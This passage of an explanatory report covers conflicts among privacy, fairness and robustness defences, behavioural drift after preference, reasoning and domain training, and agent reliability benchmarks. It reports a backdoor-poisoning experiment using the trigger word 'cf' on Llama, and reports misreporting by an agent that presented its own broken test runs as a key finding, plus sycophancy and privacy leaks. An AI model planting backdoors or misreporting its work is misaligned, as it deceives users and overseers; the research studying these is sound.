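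Developers can respond by giving more weight to the class or group that does worse. In the example, a cut-off of −1/3 makes the error rate under attack 25.2% for both classes but lowers average accuracy under attack by about two percentage points. On unaltered inputs, B cases still have an error rate of 12.2%, compared with 4.8% for A cases. A tester would therefore have to check fairness separately on unaltered inputs and under attack.

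*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) describes a more direct conflict between adversarial training and fairness training. Adversarial training pushes the boundary between classes away from the training records, but fairness training brings it closer to some of them, so a small change to one of those records is enough to move it across the boundary.

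### Measuring and combining defences

Private training can make a model more resistant to hostile training data, which is one kind of robustness. Waheed and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.2-3B on about 67,000 short texts to tell positive from negative sentiment. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the texts and gave all of these the same label. A model that learns this backdoor will assign that label to any text containing "cf". The table gives the share of test texts for which the backdoor worked.

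| Altered training texts | No defence | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Without a defence, the attacker needed to alter only one text in a thousand. Private training almost completely blocked an attack of that size but was useless against an attack fifty times larger. Private training also reduced accuracy on normal texts by up to 2.0 points at ε = 8 and by up to 7.6 points at ε = 1.

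Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern to differential privacy's protection weakening as more records act together. But the formal guarantee is much weaker than the results suggest. At ε = 1, it allows 67 records together to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e⁶⁷, or about 10²⁹, which is too large to rule anything out. The researchers observed protection at 67 texts, but another attack of the same size might succeed.

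ONION, a filter designed for this attack, did better. It deletes words that another language model scores as unlikely in context. It kept the attack's success rate between 7% and 8% at every level and reduced accuracy by about two points. It would presumably do worse against a trigger that reads like normal text.

Amulet cannot yet test adversarial training and private training on the same model, because both take place during training. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan had earlier devised a checklist to give developers a quick way to predict whether two existing defences will work together. Under this checklist, defences that act at the same stage conflict if the later one changes the whole model or dataset, since it may override the earlier one. Defences that act at different stages conflict only if the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, some developers watermark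 their own model with a backdoor to prove ownership, and private training can erase it.

The checklist was right about 90% of the time on eight combinations from earlier research and 86% of the time on 30 new ones that the researchers tested themselves. A simpler rule, which allows any two defences from different stages and no two from the same stage, was right 40% and 36% of the time. The 86% figure is the better guide to the checklist's accuracy because the earlier research helped to shape the checklist, but that figure comes entirely from image classifiers.

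According to the checklist, every pair of this section's three training methods should conflict, because each method changes the whole model during training. The checklist's alternative is to intervene at different stages, for instance by training privately and then adjusting score thresholds for each group as Rodolfa and colleagues did. But the checklist doesn't account for the effect on accuracy, and calculating the thresholds from the protected records would also use up some of the privacy budget.

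The alternative is to build both goals into a single training procedure. Researchers have done this for several pairs of defences but, according to Duddu and colleagues, have struggled to combine more than two.

### Why strict privacy rules out guaranteed fairness

Part of the conflict between privacy and fairness is logical. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, argued that differential privacy can make exactly equal error rates impossible, even for a learner that knows the whole population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof and proved a stronger result. If a training procedure satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0) and always produces a fair classifier, it can only produce classifiers that give everyone the same answer.

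The proof starts with two datasets that differ in one record. Pure differential privacy limits the ratio between their probabilities of producing any given classifier, so a classifier that can result from one dataset can also result from the other. Since we can turn any dataset into any other by changing one record at a time, every classifier the procedure can produce is a possible result for every dataset, including datasets from very different populations. If the procedure guarantees fairness, each of these classifiers must be fair for all populations.

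No useful classifier passes that test, because only one that gives everyone the same answer can. If a hiring tool recommends some people and rejects others, it must treat someone in group A differently from someone in group B. Say it rejects the first and recommends the second. Now imagine a population in which nearly everyone resembles one of these two people, and in which nearly everyone from group A is qualified and nearly everyone from group B is not. For that population, the tool is grossly unfair by any common measure.

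The theorem holds for every finite ε, even one too large to protect anybody, which suggests that the result depends on requiring the classifier to always be fair, not on strong privacy. With ε = 1 and two datasets that differ in 100 records, a classifier produced half the time from one dataset must have at least a 2 in 10⁴⁴ chance of being produced from the other. Agarwal counts even a chance that small as a breach of the fairness guarantee.

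Accepting approximate fairness does not help by itself, because the tool is extremely unfair on the imagined population. There are two ways to avoid the impossibility. One is to require fairness only with high probability, so that the procedure may very rarely produce an unfair classifier. Cummings and colleagues showed that a private learner can then be approximately fair. The other is to allow δ above zero. A result with probability up to δ on one dataset can then be impossible on a neighbouring one, and the proof's chain of reasoning fails.

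Developers already choose the second way nearly every time. *How unfair is private learning?* objects that the impossibility results cover only pure differential privacy, which is rarely used in practice. VaultGemma, for example, has a δ above zero. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) explains that existing algorithms with δ above zero do not contradict the theorem. One of these, from *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019), trains a model normally and then privately adjusts its decisions to equalise error rates. Another builds the fairness requirement into training and does not need to know a person's group when it makes a decision.

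Privacy may also be blamed too much for the loss of accuracy. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some populations, even without a privacy requirement, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

### Private training with a fairness limit

Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, developed a more general algorithm, RaCO-DP, which lets the developer set the largest acceptable gap between groups. For demographic parity, the requirement is

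selection rate in a group − selection rate among everyone else ≤ γ

The fairness constraint allows a tolerance γ because exact equality between groups is generally infeasible under differential privacy. The main difficulty is that private training clips each record's gradient separately, while a gap between groups depends on many records at once.

In each step, the algorithm draws a random batch, adds up the model's predictions for each group, and adds noise to these totals. It uses the noisy totals to estimate the gap, then raises the penalty for unfairness if the gap is above γ and lowers it if the gap is below. The algorithm also uses the noisy totals to calculate how much each record contributes to the penalty, so it can compute a separate gradient for every record, clip it and add noise as usual. The totals are the only extra information it takes from the data, which keeps the additional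 privacy loss low.

On a large collection of celebrity photographs, a network with 6.4 million parameters reached 90% accuracy with a gap of 10 percentage points at ε = 1, compared with 95% accuracy without privacy. With logistic regression on tables of personal data, the private version sometimes came close to the non-private one, because these models have few parameters and need only a few dozen steps, so each step can use less noise. The algorithm also handled 18 groups at once.

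Yaghini and colleagues suggest that privacy and fairness may conflict less than researchers had believed. They also cite a study of image classifiers that found no major conflict in models that generalise well, although it compared only error rates. For simple models with plenty of data, this seems right. But a 10-point gap in selection rates is large for hiring or lending, and privacy still reduced accuracy by five points. The formula for ε and δ guarantees privacy for any data, but the proof about training shows only that the algorithm approaches a point where further small changes bring little improvement. The researchers therefore had to check by experiment whether the finished model met the fairness limit. In one test without noise, the algorithm could not meet a strict limit on missed cases because clipping distorted the gradients too much.

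Noise can also improve fairness if it goes in a different place. Under local differential privacy, people randomise their own data before anyone collects it. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, apply this only to sensitive attributes such as race or sex. In the simplest version, with two groups, a person reports the true group with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

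and the other group otherwise. At ε = 1, 73% of the answers are true. If the groups are the same size and 60% of one and 40% of the other have good outcomes in the data, the recorded gap shrinks from 20 points to about 9. A model trained on these records has less opportunity to learn a link between group and outcome. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that, for a class of optimal classifiers, less biased training data lead to fairer decisions, and they know of no impossibility result for this setting. The method protects only the sensitive attribute, though. The rest of a claimant's file remains as it was, and may be enough to identify the person.

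### Many data holders, some of them hostile

Hospitals or banks that may not share their records can still train a model together. Each calculates gradients on its own data and sends them to a central server, which combines them and updates the model. Robustness here means that training succeeds even if some participants send false gradients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, calculated the lowest error that any such system can achieve if the participants do not trust the server with their data. There are n participants with m records each, and f of them are hostile. The model has d parameters, and G measures how much the honest participants' data differ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at least

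d / (ε² n m²) + (f / n) × 1 / (ε² m²) + (f / n) × G²

The term with d comes from privacy alone. Each hospital must add noise to every parameter it sends, and this noise partly averages out over the n hospitals. The term with G² comes from robustness alone. A hostile hospital can send gradients that look like those of an honest hospital with unusual patients, so the more the honest hospitals differ, the more damage it can do unnoticed. The middle term is added when both are required, because the noise that protects patients also makes false gradients harder to detect.

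Suppose that ten hospitals train a model with 1,000 parameters at ε = 0.01, two of them are hostile and G = 1. Only the relative sizes of these numbers are meaningful:

| Cost | 1,000 records each | 2,000 records each | 10,000 records each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Both together | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.00002 |
| Robustness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Doubling the number of records cuts the error due to privacy and the joint error to a quarter, because both contain 1/m², but it doesn't reduce the error due to robustness. When each hospital has 10,000 records, nearly all the remaining error comes from the hostile hospitals, and the only ways to reduce it are to admit fewer of them or to make the honest hospitals' data more alike.

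The joint error from requiring both privacy and robustness is f/d times the error from privacy alone, which is 2/1,000 here and would be two in a million for a model with a million parameters. The joint error stays this small only if the server combines the gradients well. Allouah and colleagues designed a method that matches the lower limit, up to logarithmic factors, for losses with a single well-defined minimum. The known guarantees for older methods, such as taking the median of the gradients, allow a joint error d times larger, which would be twice the privacy error in this example.

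The formula holds only if fewer than half the participants are hostile, since robustness is otherwise impossible in general. The lower limit also applies only to very strong privacy, which in this example means an ε of at most about 0.02. The proof covers one of the simplest learning tasks, estimating an average.

If the participants trust the server, privacy and robustness can reinforce each other. The server receives the true gradients, checks for suspicious ones and adds noise only to the combined result. Both goals then largely require that no small set of records change the outcome much, so a procedure that resists a few false records needs little noise to hide any single record. Allouah and colleagues cite proofs of this mutual benefit but doubt that hospitals and banks can rely on a trusted server, because these institutions must protect their data at every stage.

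### From classifiers to generative models

Some of these results apply to large generative models better than others, and the table of side effects is the least certain to apply. Adversarial training in its original form and the usual fairness measures don't suit free text. Generalisation error is also less informative as a measure of memorisation, because generative models overfit little but can still repeat training text word for word. Other measures of memorisation exist for these models, but the survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan concentrates on classifiers. Even the experiment with Llama used the model as a classifier with two possible answers.

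The impossibility theorem is about classifiers, but the first half of its proof applies to any kind of model. Under pure differential privacy, any model that could result from training on one dataset could also result from training on any other. A developer therefore could not guarantee with certainty that a language model trained on claim files had learned the rules in them. As with fairness, this obstacle disappears if δ is above zero or if the guarantee only has to hold with high probability.

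The results on hostile participants depend on who holds the data. A company that collects text on its own servers is closest to the trusted-server case, where privacy and robustness can support each other. Hospitals that fine-tune a shared language model without pooling their records face a harder case. Their main problem is that protecting privacy lowers the performance of a model with billions of parameters. They could reduce this loss by training only a small set of added parameters, as Waheed and colleagues did with Llama. But neither arrangement keeps out hostile text supplied by honest participants. A claims office, for example, may trust its own server and still train on letters written by employers who want to influence the result.

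## What happens to the other requirements when a language model is trained for one?

Training a language model for one goal usually changes how well it meets others, and it is hard to predict whether it will do better or worse on them. In one set of tests, models trained on human preferences became better at recognising wrongdoing but less truthful and more likely to reveal private details. In another, small models trained to reason became more toxic in most cases, although some leaked less personal data. Nearly all the before-and-after evidence comes from models much smaller than today's leading ones.

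### How behaviour drifts

Training a language model for one requirement can weaken another, as in the safety tax, where safety training weakens reasoning. Post-training adjusts parameters that the model uses for all its behaviour, but the loss or reward covers only part of that behaviour. Suppose a claims office rewards a model for answering adjudicators' questions fully. The adjustments that lead it to explain wage rules in more detail may also lead it to disclose more about a claimant's illness. If no training example involves a detail that the model should withhold, the reward does not discourage this change.

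Researchers call this behavioural drift and often measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x, let Q be the original model's probability of giving each response y, and P the retrained model's:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y | x) × ln [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)]

The sum covers all possible responses, and it is zero if training changed nothing. Suppose there are only two responses to a request for private details, refusing and revealing, and the original model chooses each half the time. If the retrained model refuses 90% of the time, the divergence is

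0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

If it refuses only 10% of the time, the divergence is also 0.37. The measure gives the size of a change but not whether it was an improvement.

Preference training normally penalises a model's divergence from its original behaviour, averaged over the training prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 asks for private details, a divergence of 0.37 on those prompts adds only 0.00037 to the average. A model can therefore stay close to its original behaviour overall and still change a great deal on rare, sensitive requests.

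To detect how training a model for one requirement changes the others, researchers need to test several requirements together. *DecodingTrust*, a test suite published in 2023 for OpenAI's GPT models, covers eight areas, including toxicity, stereotypes, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. One of its privacy tests puts personal details of five people into the prompt and then asks the model for one of those details. *TrustLLM* (2024) added further benchmarks. Researchers first used these suites mainly to compare finished chat models. Later studies ran the same kinds of test on a model before and after a change.

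### Training on human preferences

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, made the first systematic comparison of this kind. They used three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They trained them on about 100,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained one copy of it using a reward model and another directly on the pairs.

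| Test | Average result after training | Step that caused most of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognise a wrong action | fell from 56.8% to about 39% | both |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | rose by 150% | imitation |
| Answering factual questions truthfully | fell by 25% | imitation |
| Revealing private details | rose by 12% | preference training |
| Toxicity | almost unchanged | the steps roughly cancelled out |

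The usual penalty measures how far the model diverges from its state after the imitation step. Most of the harmful changes in stereotyping and truthfulness had already occurred by then, so the penalty could not have prevented them.

Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users, a tendency called sycophancy. They test for stereotypes by asking the model whether it agrees with a biased statement, so "yes" is always the wrong answer. But they test ethics by asking whether an action is against human morality, and they use only immoral actions, so "yes" is always right. A model that simply said "yes" more often would do worse on the first test and better on the second. Some of the improvement in ethics scores may therefore come from sycophancy rather than better judgement.

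### Training to reason

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with chat models of the same family and size, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Developers had made the reasoning models in three ways:

- fine-tuning on written-out solutions
- reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as correct answers
- distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a stronger one

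The researchers tested safety (refusing harmful requests), toxicity, stereotyping, moral judgement, privacy, and robustness to questions about events after the training data end.

Average accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 49.8% to 70.8%, while the safety score fell from 80% to 20%, but the two results cover different groups of models. The 70.8% is an average of three models with 1.5 billion parameters. The one trained by reinforcement learning scored 87.2% and the distilled one 82.8%, but the fine-tuned one scored 42.4%, below the chat model. The safety score covers only distilled models, and Kini and colleagues give no individual results for it. Their summary chart also uses the training method with the worst average for each of four other measures, taking stereotyping from reinforcement learning and toxicity, ethics and privacy from fine-tuning, so it overstates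 how badly any single method did overall.

The individual results allow a fairer comparison, in which each reasoning model is set against its own chat model. The averages before and after are:

| Measure | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, out of 100 | 24 → 42 | 10 → 31 | 20 → 20 |
| Stereotyped answers when told to ignore content rules | 2% → 7% | 2% → 11% | 2% → 9% |
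| Correct moral judgements, among those given | 60% → 26% | 77% → 53% | 53% → 52% |
| Private details leaked on direct request | 86% → 97% | 92% → 89% | 85% → 81% |
| Leaked after three examples of disclosure | 96% → 88% | 96% → 81% | 97% → 50% |
| Leaked after three examples of refusal | 32% → 83% | 14% → 14% | 28% → 5% |

Kini and colleagues compare each training route with the average of all five chat models and conclude that fine-tuning raised toxicity most. But when each model is compared with its own chat model, the increase is slightly larger for the models trained by reinforcement learning than for the fine-tuned ones. Not all of these pairs are strict before-and-after comparisons. DeepScaleR, the smallest model in the reinforcement learning group, started from the distilled DeepSeek model of the same size. Their toxicity scores are almost identical (23.6 and 23.3), so reinforcement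 learning probably added little toxicity here.

The effect of fine-tuning on privacy depended on the prompt. Fine-tuned models leaked slightly less than chat models after three examples of disclosure, but more when asked directly. The gap was largest when the prompt contained three examples of refusing to disclose. Most chat models followed those examples, but the fine-tuned models still leaked 83% of the time, compared with 32% for their chat counterparts and 22% across all five chat models. An office that relied on such examples to protect claimants would lose most of that protection after fine-tuning.

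Distilled models leaked less on average in all three settings. But after examples of disclosure, the smallest one leaked in 40% of cases and refused in 7%, so it did neither in more than half. Some of the apparent gain in privacy may therefore come from models failing to give a usable answer.

Under neutral instructions, the average rate of stereotyping in the reinforcement learning group rose from 6% to 14%. Nearly all of that increase came from one model, DeepScaleR, which gave stereotyped answers 43% of the time, compared with 16% for its chat model. The two larger models in the group hardly changed.

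Kini and colleagues measured KL divergence for the models with 1.5 billion parameters. On neutral ethics prompts, it was 410 for the fine-tuned model, 27 for the distilled one and 19 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. Ordinary instruction training had produced a divergence of only 9. The fine-tuned model also had the worst results on ethics, so the measure does give some warning of trouble. But a reasoning model's intermediate steps also add to the total:

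KL(reasoning and answer) = KL(reasoning) + average KL(answer, given the reasoning)

A model that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning with an average divergence of 0.1 per token has a total divergence of 300, even if its final answers never change. Kini and colleagues therefore treat the measure as a diagnostic and do not claim that drift caused the failures.

### Real failures and broken formats

Some of the lowest scores come partly from answers in the wrong format. For questions about events in 2023, the main accuracy score counts only outputs that exactly match the expected answer. All three fine-tuned models scored zero, but their chat models averaged only 8%. A more lenient score counts any output that contains the right answer. On that score, the distilled models fell only from 15% to 13%, even though their exact matches had dropped from 7% to under 1%, so their problem was mostly format.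 The fine-tuned models fell from 14% to 9%, so most of their loss remains. The lenient score may be too generous to models that write at length, because a long output can mention the right answer without choosing it.

The ethics results are similarly mixed. The smallest fine-tuned model apparently refused all the short moral questions, but none when the prompt included five worked examples, so without them it had probably failed to give its verdict in the expected form. Even with the examples, the two larger fine-tuned models refused 81% and 90% of questions, so format alone is unlikely to explain their results. Their 26% accuracy without examples covers only the minority of questions they answered.

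For a buyer, an answer in the wrong format is still a failure, but it is a failure of effectiveness. Software that expects "wrong" or "not wrong" cannot use a page of reasoning, however sound. Better formatting might fix this, but a model that reveals a claimant's address after being given examples of refusal needs a different remedy.

### Larger models and what their developers report

These results may not apply to the largest models. Kini and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models with 70 billion parameters, and they found no steady trend among the smaller ones. Distillation raised the toxicity score by 11 points at 1.5 billion parameters but lowered it by 17 at 7 billion and by 5 at 14 billion. Developers of leading models can also add safety training after reasoning training. Li and colleagues expected their findings to hold for larger models because earlier research had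 found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy, but that argument is about the effect of size rather than training.

Developers' own reports do little to settle the question. Kini and colleagues checked which of their six areas each report covered:

| Reports | Safety | Stereotyping and bias | Toxicity, privacy, ethics, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, DeepScaleR, s1 and s1.1 | no | no | no |
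| Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | yes | no | no |
| OpenAI o1, GPT-4 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | yes | no |

The table may be too strict in places, since OpenAI's GPT-4 report did include a toxicity test. But these reports don't show whether reasoning training weakened a model's protection of private details.

### Specialising a model for one field

Organisations can also cause drift when they adapt a model to their own work. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters for healthcare, law and finance. Gemma-2 2B lost 10% to 13% of its original score on a truthfulness test after training on healthcare or finance. Llama 3.2 1B's score rose slightly after training on law or finance but fell after healthcare, so the same data can affect two models in opposite ways.

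Both of these models had learned to refuse harmful requests, and specialisation weakened this only modestly. The share of harmful requests they did not refuse rose by about three percentage points on average. The largest increase was for Gemma on healthcare, from 1.5% to 11.8%. The third model, TinyLlama, had refused no harmful requests even before specialisation.

Paramkusham also tried three ways of preserving safety, and none reduced harmful answers in the two safety-trained models:

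- Training on pairs of better and worse answers had no effect. The logs show that the model barely learned to tell them apart.
- Mixing safety examples into the specialist data raised the share of unrefused requests by almost ten points.
- Merging in a separately trained safety adapter, a small set of added parameters, left refusals almost unchanged but made Gemma less truthful.

The likely cause is the safety data, which came from the same Anthropic dataset that Li and colleagues used. Most of its preferred answers are helpful replies, not refusals. When Paramkusham applied the safety adapter to Gemma without any specialist training, the share of requests the model did not refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%.

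The study's first version wrongly reported that Llama failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests after legal training; the corrected figure was 10%. The program that counted refusals searched for phrases such as "I can't", but missed them when the model used a curly apostrophe. Even the corrected figure counts any answer without a recognised refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, whether or not the answer was harmful. The study did not test privacy, and it tested bias on only 100 examples, too few to detect small changes.

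### Compressing a model

An agency that runs a model on its own computers may also compress it by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 6.5 gigabytes at four bits. In *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied two quantisation methods, AWQ and GPTQ, to LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, an older model from Meta.

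Both compression methods, AWQ and GPTQ, largely preserved the model's scores at eight bits. At four bits, accuracy on general knowledge questions hardly changed, but the other results depended on the method. AWQ kept robustness close to or above its original level and improved the ethics score. With GPTQ, accuracy on deliberately altered text fell by more than 10%, and ethics and robustness to unfamiliar questions also got much worse. The fairness of GPTQ's income predictions declined at four bits but was high again at three, so results at one level of compression are a poor guide to results at the next. Lu and colleagues did not test privacy.

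Having the three-, four- and eight-bit versions of a model vote on each answer improved robustness and ethics scores by up to 5.8% over the uncompressed model. But the three versions together need 15 bits per parameter, which gives up nearly all the memory that compression saves. The combined versions also scored lower overall on these tests than an uncompressed model with 7 billion parameters, so a smaller model may sometimes be the better choice.

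### Uneven results in mental health support

More recent and much larger models also perform unevenly. In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose and six specialised models on mental health support across eight areas, including reliability, crisis handling, fairness, privacy, robustness and sycophancy. No model did well in all eight.

GPT-5.1 came first in mental health knowledge and emotional support. Its ratings also varied least when the researchers changed a client's race, gender, age, religion or social class but kept the same problem. They varied by at most 0.04 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.29 for PsycoLLM, a specialised model. Even the larger gap is small, though it might matter to someone in distress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at recognising complex emotions, but its overall score for emotional support fell from 4.59 to 1.92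 when the researchers added heavy errors and noise to clients' messages. General-purpose models typically leaked private information in more than half of the privacy tests.

Specialised models leaked somewhat less, though still typically in over 40% of cases, and their replies worsened more gradually as messages became noisier. But they were worse at identifying crises, and one, MentalLLaMA, answered only 24.7% of the knowledge questions correctly. Xiong and colleagues did not compare the specialised models with the models they were built from, so the results can't show how much of these differences came from specialisation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded many of the answers, which may have favoured GPT-5.1.

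### Limiting the drift

Kini and colleagues recommend rewarding the other requirements during reasoning training. In simplified form, the developer would maximise

task score + a × privacy score + b × safety score − β × KL on sensitive prompts

The weights a, b and β set how much each term counts. If a and b are too small, the model can still drift, and if they are too large, it may refuse harmless requests. The added terms have no effect unless the training data includes sensitive prompts. Kini and colleagues did not test such a method, and Paramkusham found that examples labelled as safety data can make the problem worse. The examples have to demonstrate the exact behaviour that the developer wants to keep, such as withholding an address. Li and colleagues look for harmful examples by estimating how much each one contributed to a change in behaviour. They suggest removing the worst ones,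 but did not test this by retraining a model without them.

Because none of these remedies is reliable yet, Paramkusham recommends testing several requirements again after every adaptation. KL divergence on sensitive prompts can be a first check because it needs no correct answers and shows where behaviour has changed most, but only a direct test can show whether the change was harmful. If a claims office fine-tunes a model on its files and compresses it to fit its own server, it has to test the compressed version, because either step may have weakened a different requirement. It also has to test the exact copy it will use. When Paramkusham trained Gemma on finance and safety examples three times, changing only the random seed, the three copies failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests.

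## How dependably do current AI agents work?

Current AI agents can complete much harder tasks than the agents of 2024, but their dependability has improved much less in the available tests. An agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, or fail because someone reworded the instruction. On real professional projects, even the best agents usually produce work that a client or employer would reject. Models differ widely in how well they resist attacks and how often they cheat.

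### Separating reliability from accuracy

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single run. A claims office can't tell from that figure whether the agent would handle the same claim correctly tomorrow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) adds four requirements borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. An agent should behave the same way on repeated runs (consistency), keep working when conditions change (robustness), give warning of its likely failures (predictability) and do little harm when it fails (safety).

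The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The latest from each were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

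Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence.

If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task, then

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs gets a consistency score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task. Three successes give 0.04, and five successes or five failures give 1. An agent that always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent. This is deliberate, because accuracy already counts the failures.

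Suppose two agents each have 80% accuracy on ten tasks. One always completes the same eight tasks and never the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other completes each task in four out of five runs, so its consistency is 0.36. An office could give the first agent the eight tasks it can do and leave the other two to staff, but staff would have to check everything the second agent did.

Running each task five times makes inconsistent agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent whose success on every task was a coin toss would have an expected score of 0.2, not 0, because five tosses sometimes come out all or nearly all the same.

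Inconsistency matters more when an agent has to repeat a task. With a 90% chance of success on each run, and if the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ = 0.43

If runs are independent, an agent needs a 98.7% success rate to have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row. But runs on the same task may not be independent. An agent that always completes 90% of its tasks and always fails the rest will succeed eight times in a row on 90% of its tasks. An agent with 90% average accuracy could therefore succeed eight times in a row on anywhere from 43% to 90% of tasks, and only repeated runs can show where it falls in that range.

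### What has improved

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability, an average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's structured customer service tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks allow more ways to fail.

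Outcome consistency remained low in all the models, including the latest. The team had switched off the random choice of tokens where the model allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the developer's servers. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The amount of computing they used also varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task.

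The results for robustness were uneven. The team measured it as

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

with a maximum of 1. If tool failures lower an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, for example, its robustness is 0.9. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. But many did worse when the instruction was worded differently, as when a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The latest models were only modestly better at this. The ratio may also hide some of the problem because it compares averages. If new wording makes an agent fail ten tasks that it had completed and complete ten that it had failed, its robustness is still 1. In a claims office, sensitivity to wording could also make the system unfair to people who write in a second language.

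Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports don't help anyone find the failures. Finding them requires discrimination, which means the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. Discrimination matters more than calibration to an office that wants an agent to refer doubtful cases to a person.

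Newer agents also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the team looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and customers who talked the agent out of a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. The safety score combines frequency and severity:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

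An agent gets a safety score of 0.98 whether it commits violations of medium severity (0.5) on 4% of tasks or violations of the highest severity (1.0) on 2%, although few airlines would consider the two equally safe. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat any decline in safety as a separate warning.

These results come from two benchmarks, and there were only 26 tasks on τ-bench, so a single task changes accuracy by nearly four percentage points. The team used one set of connecting software for each benchmark, and different software might change the results, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in the ARC Prize tests. Another language model judged whether agents had broken the rules, and it can make mistakes. Switching off random choice may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

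How much reliability an agent needs depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. The agent in Colorado works as an assistant, since adjudicators check its drafts.

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested whether agents could do its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received roughly the information a new employee would get, and attempted each task once without human help.

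Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, but they caution that this does not mean the models did 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This mistake is more serious than an obviously broken file, because a reader who saw only the report might well have believed the finding.

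In November, Epoch tested six models again, including newer ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

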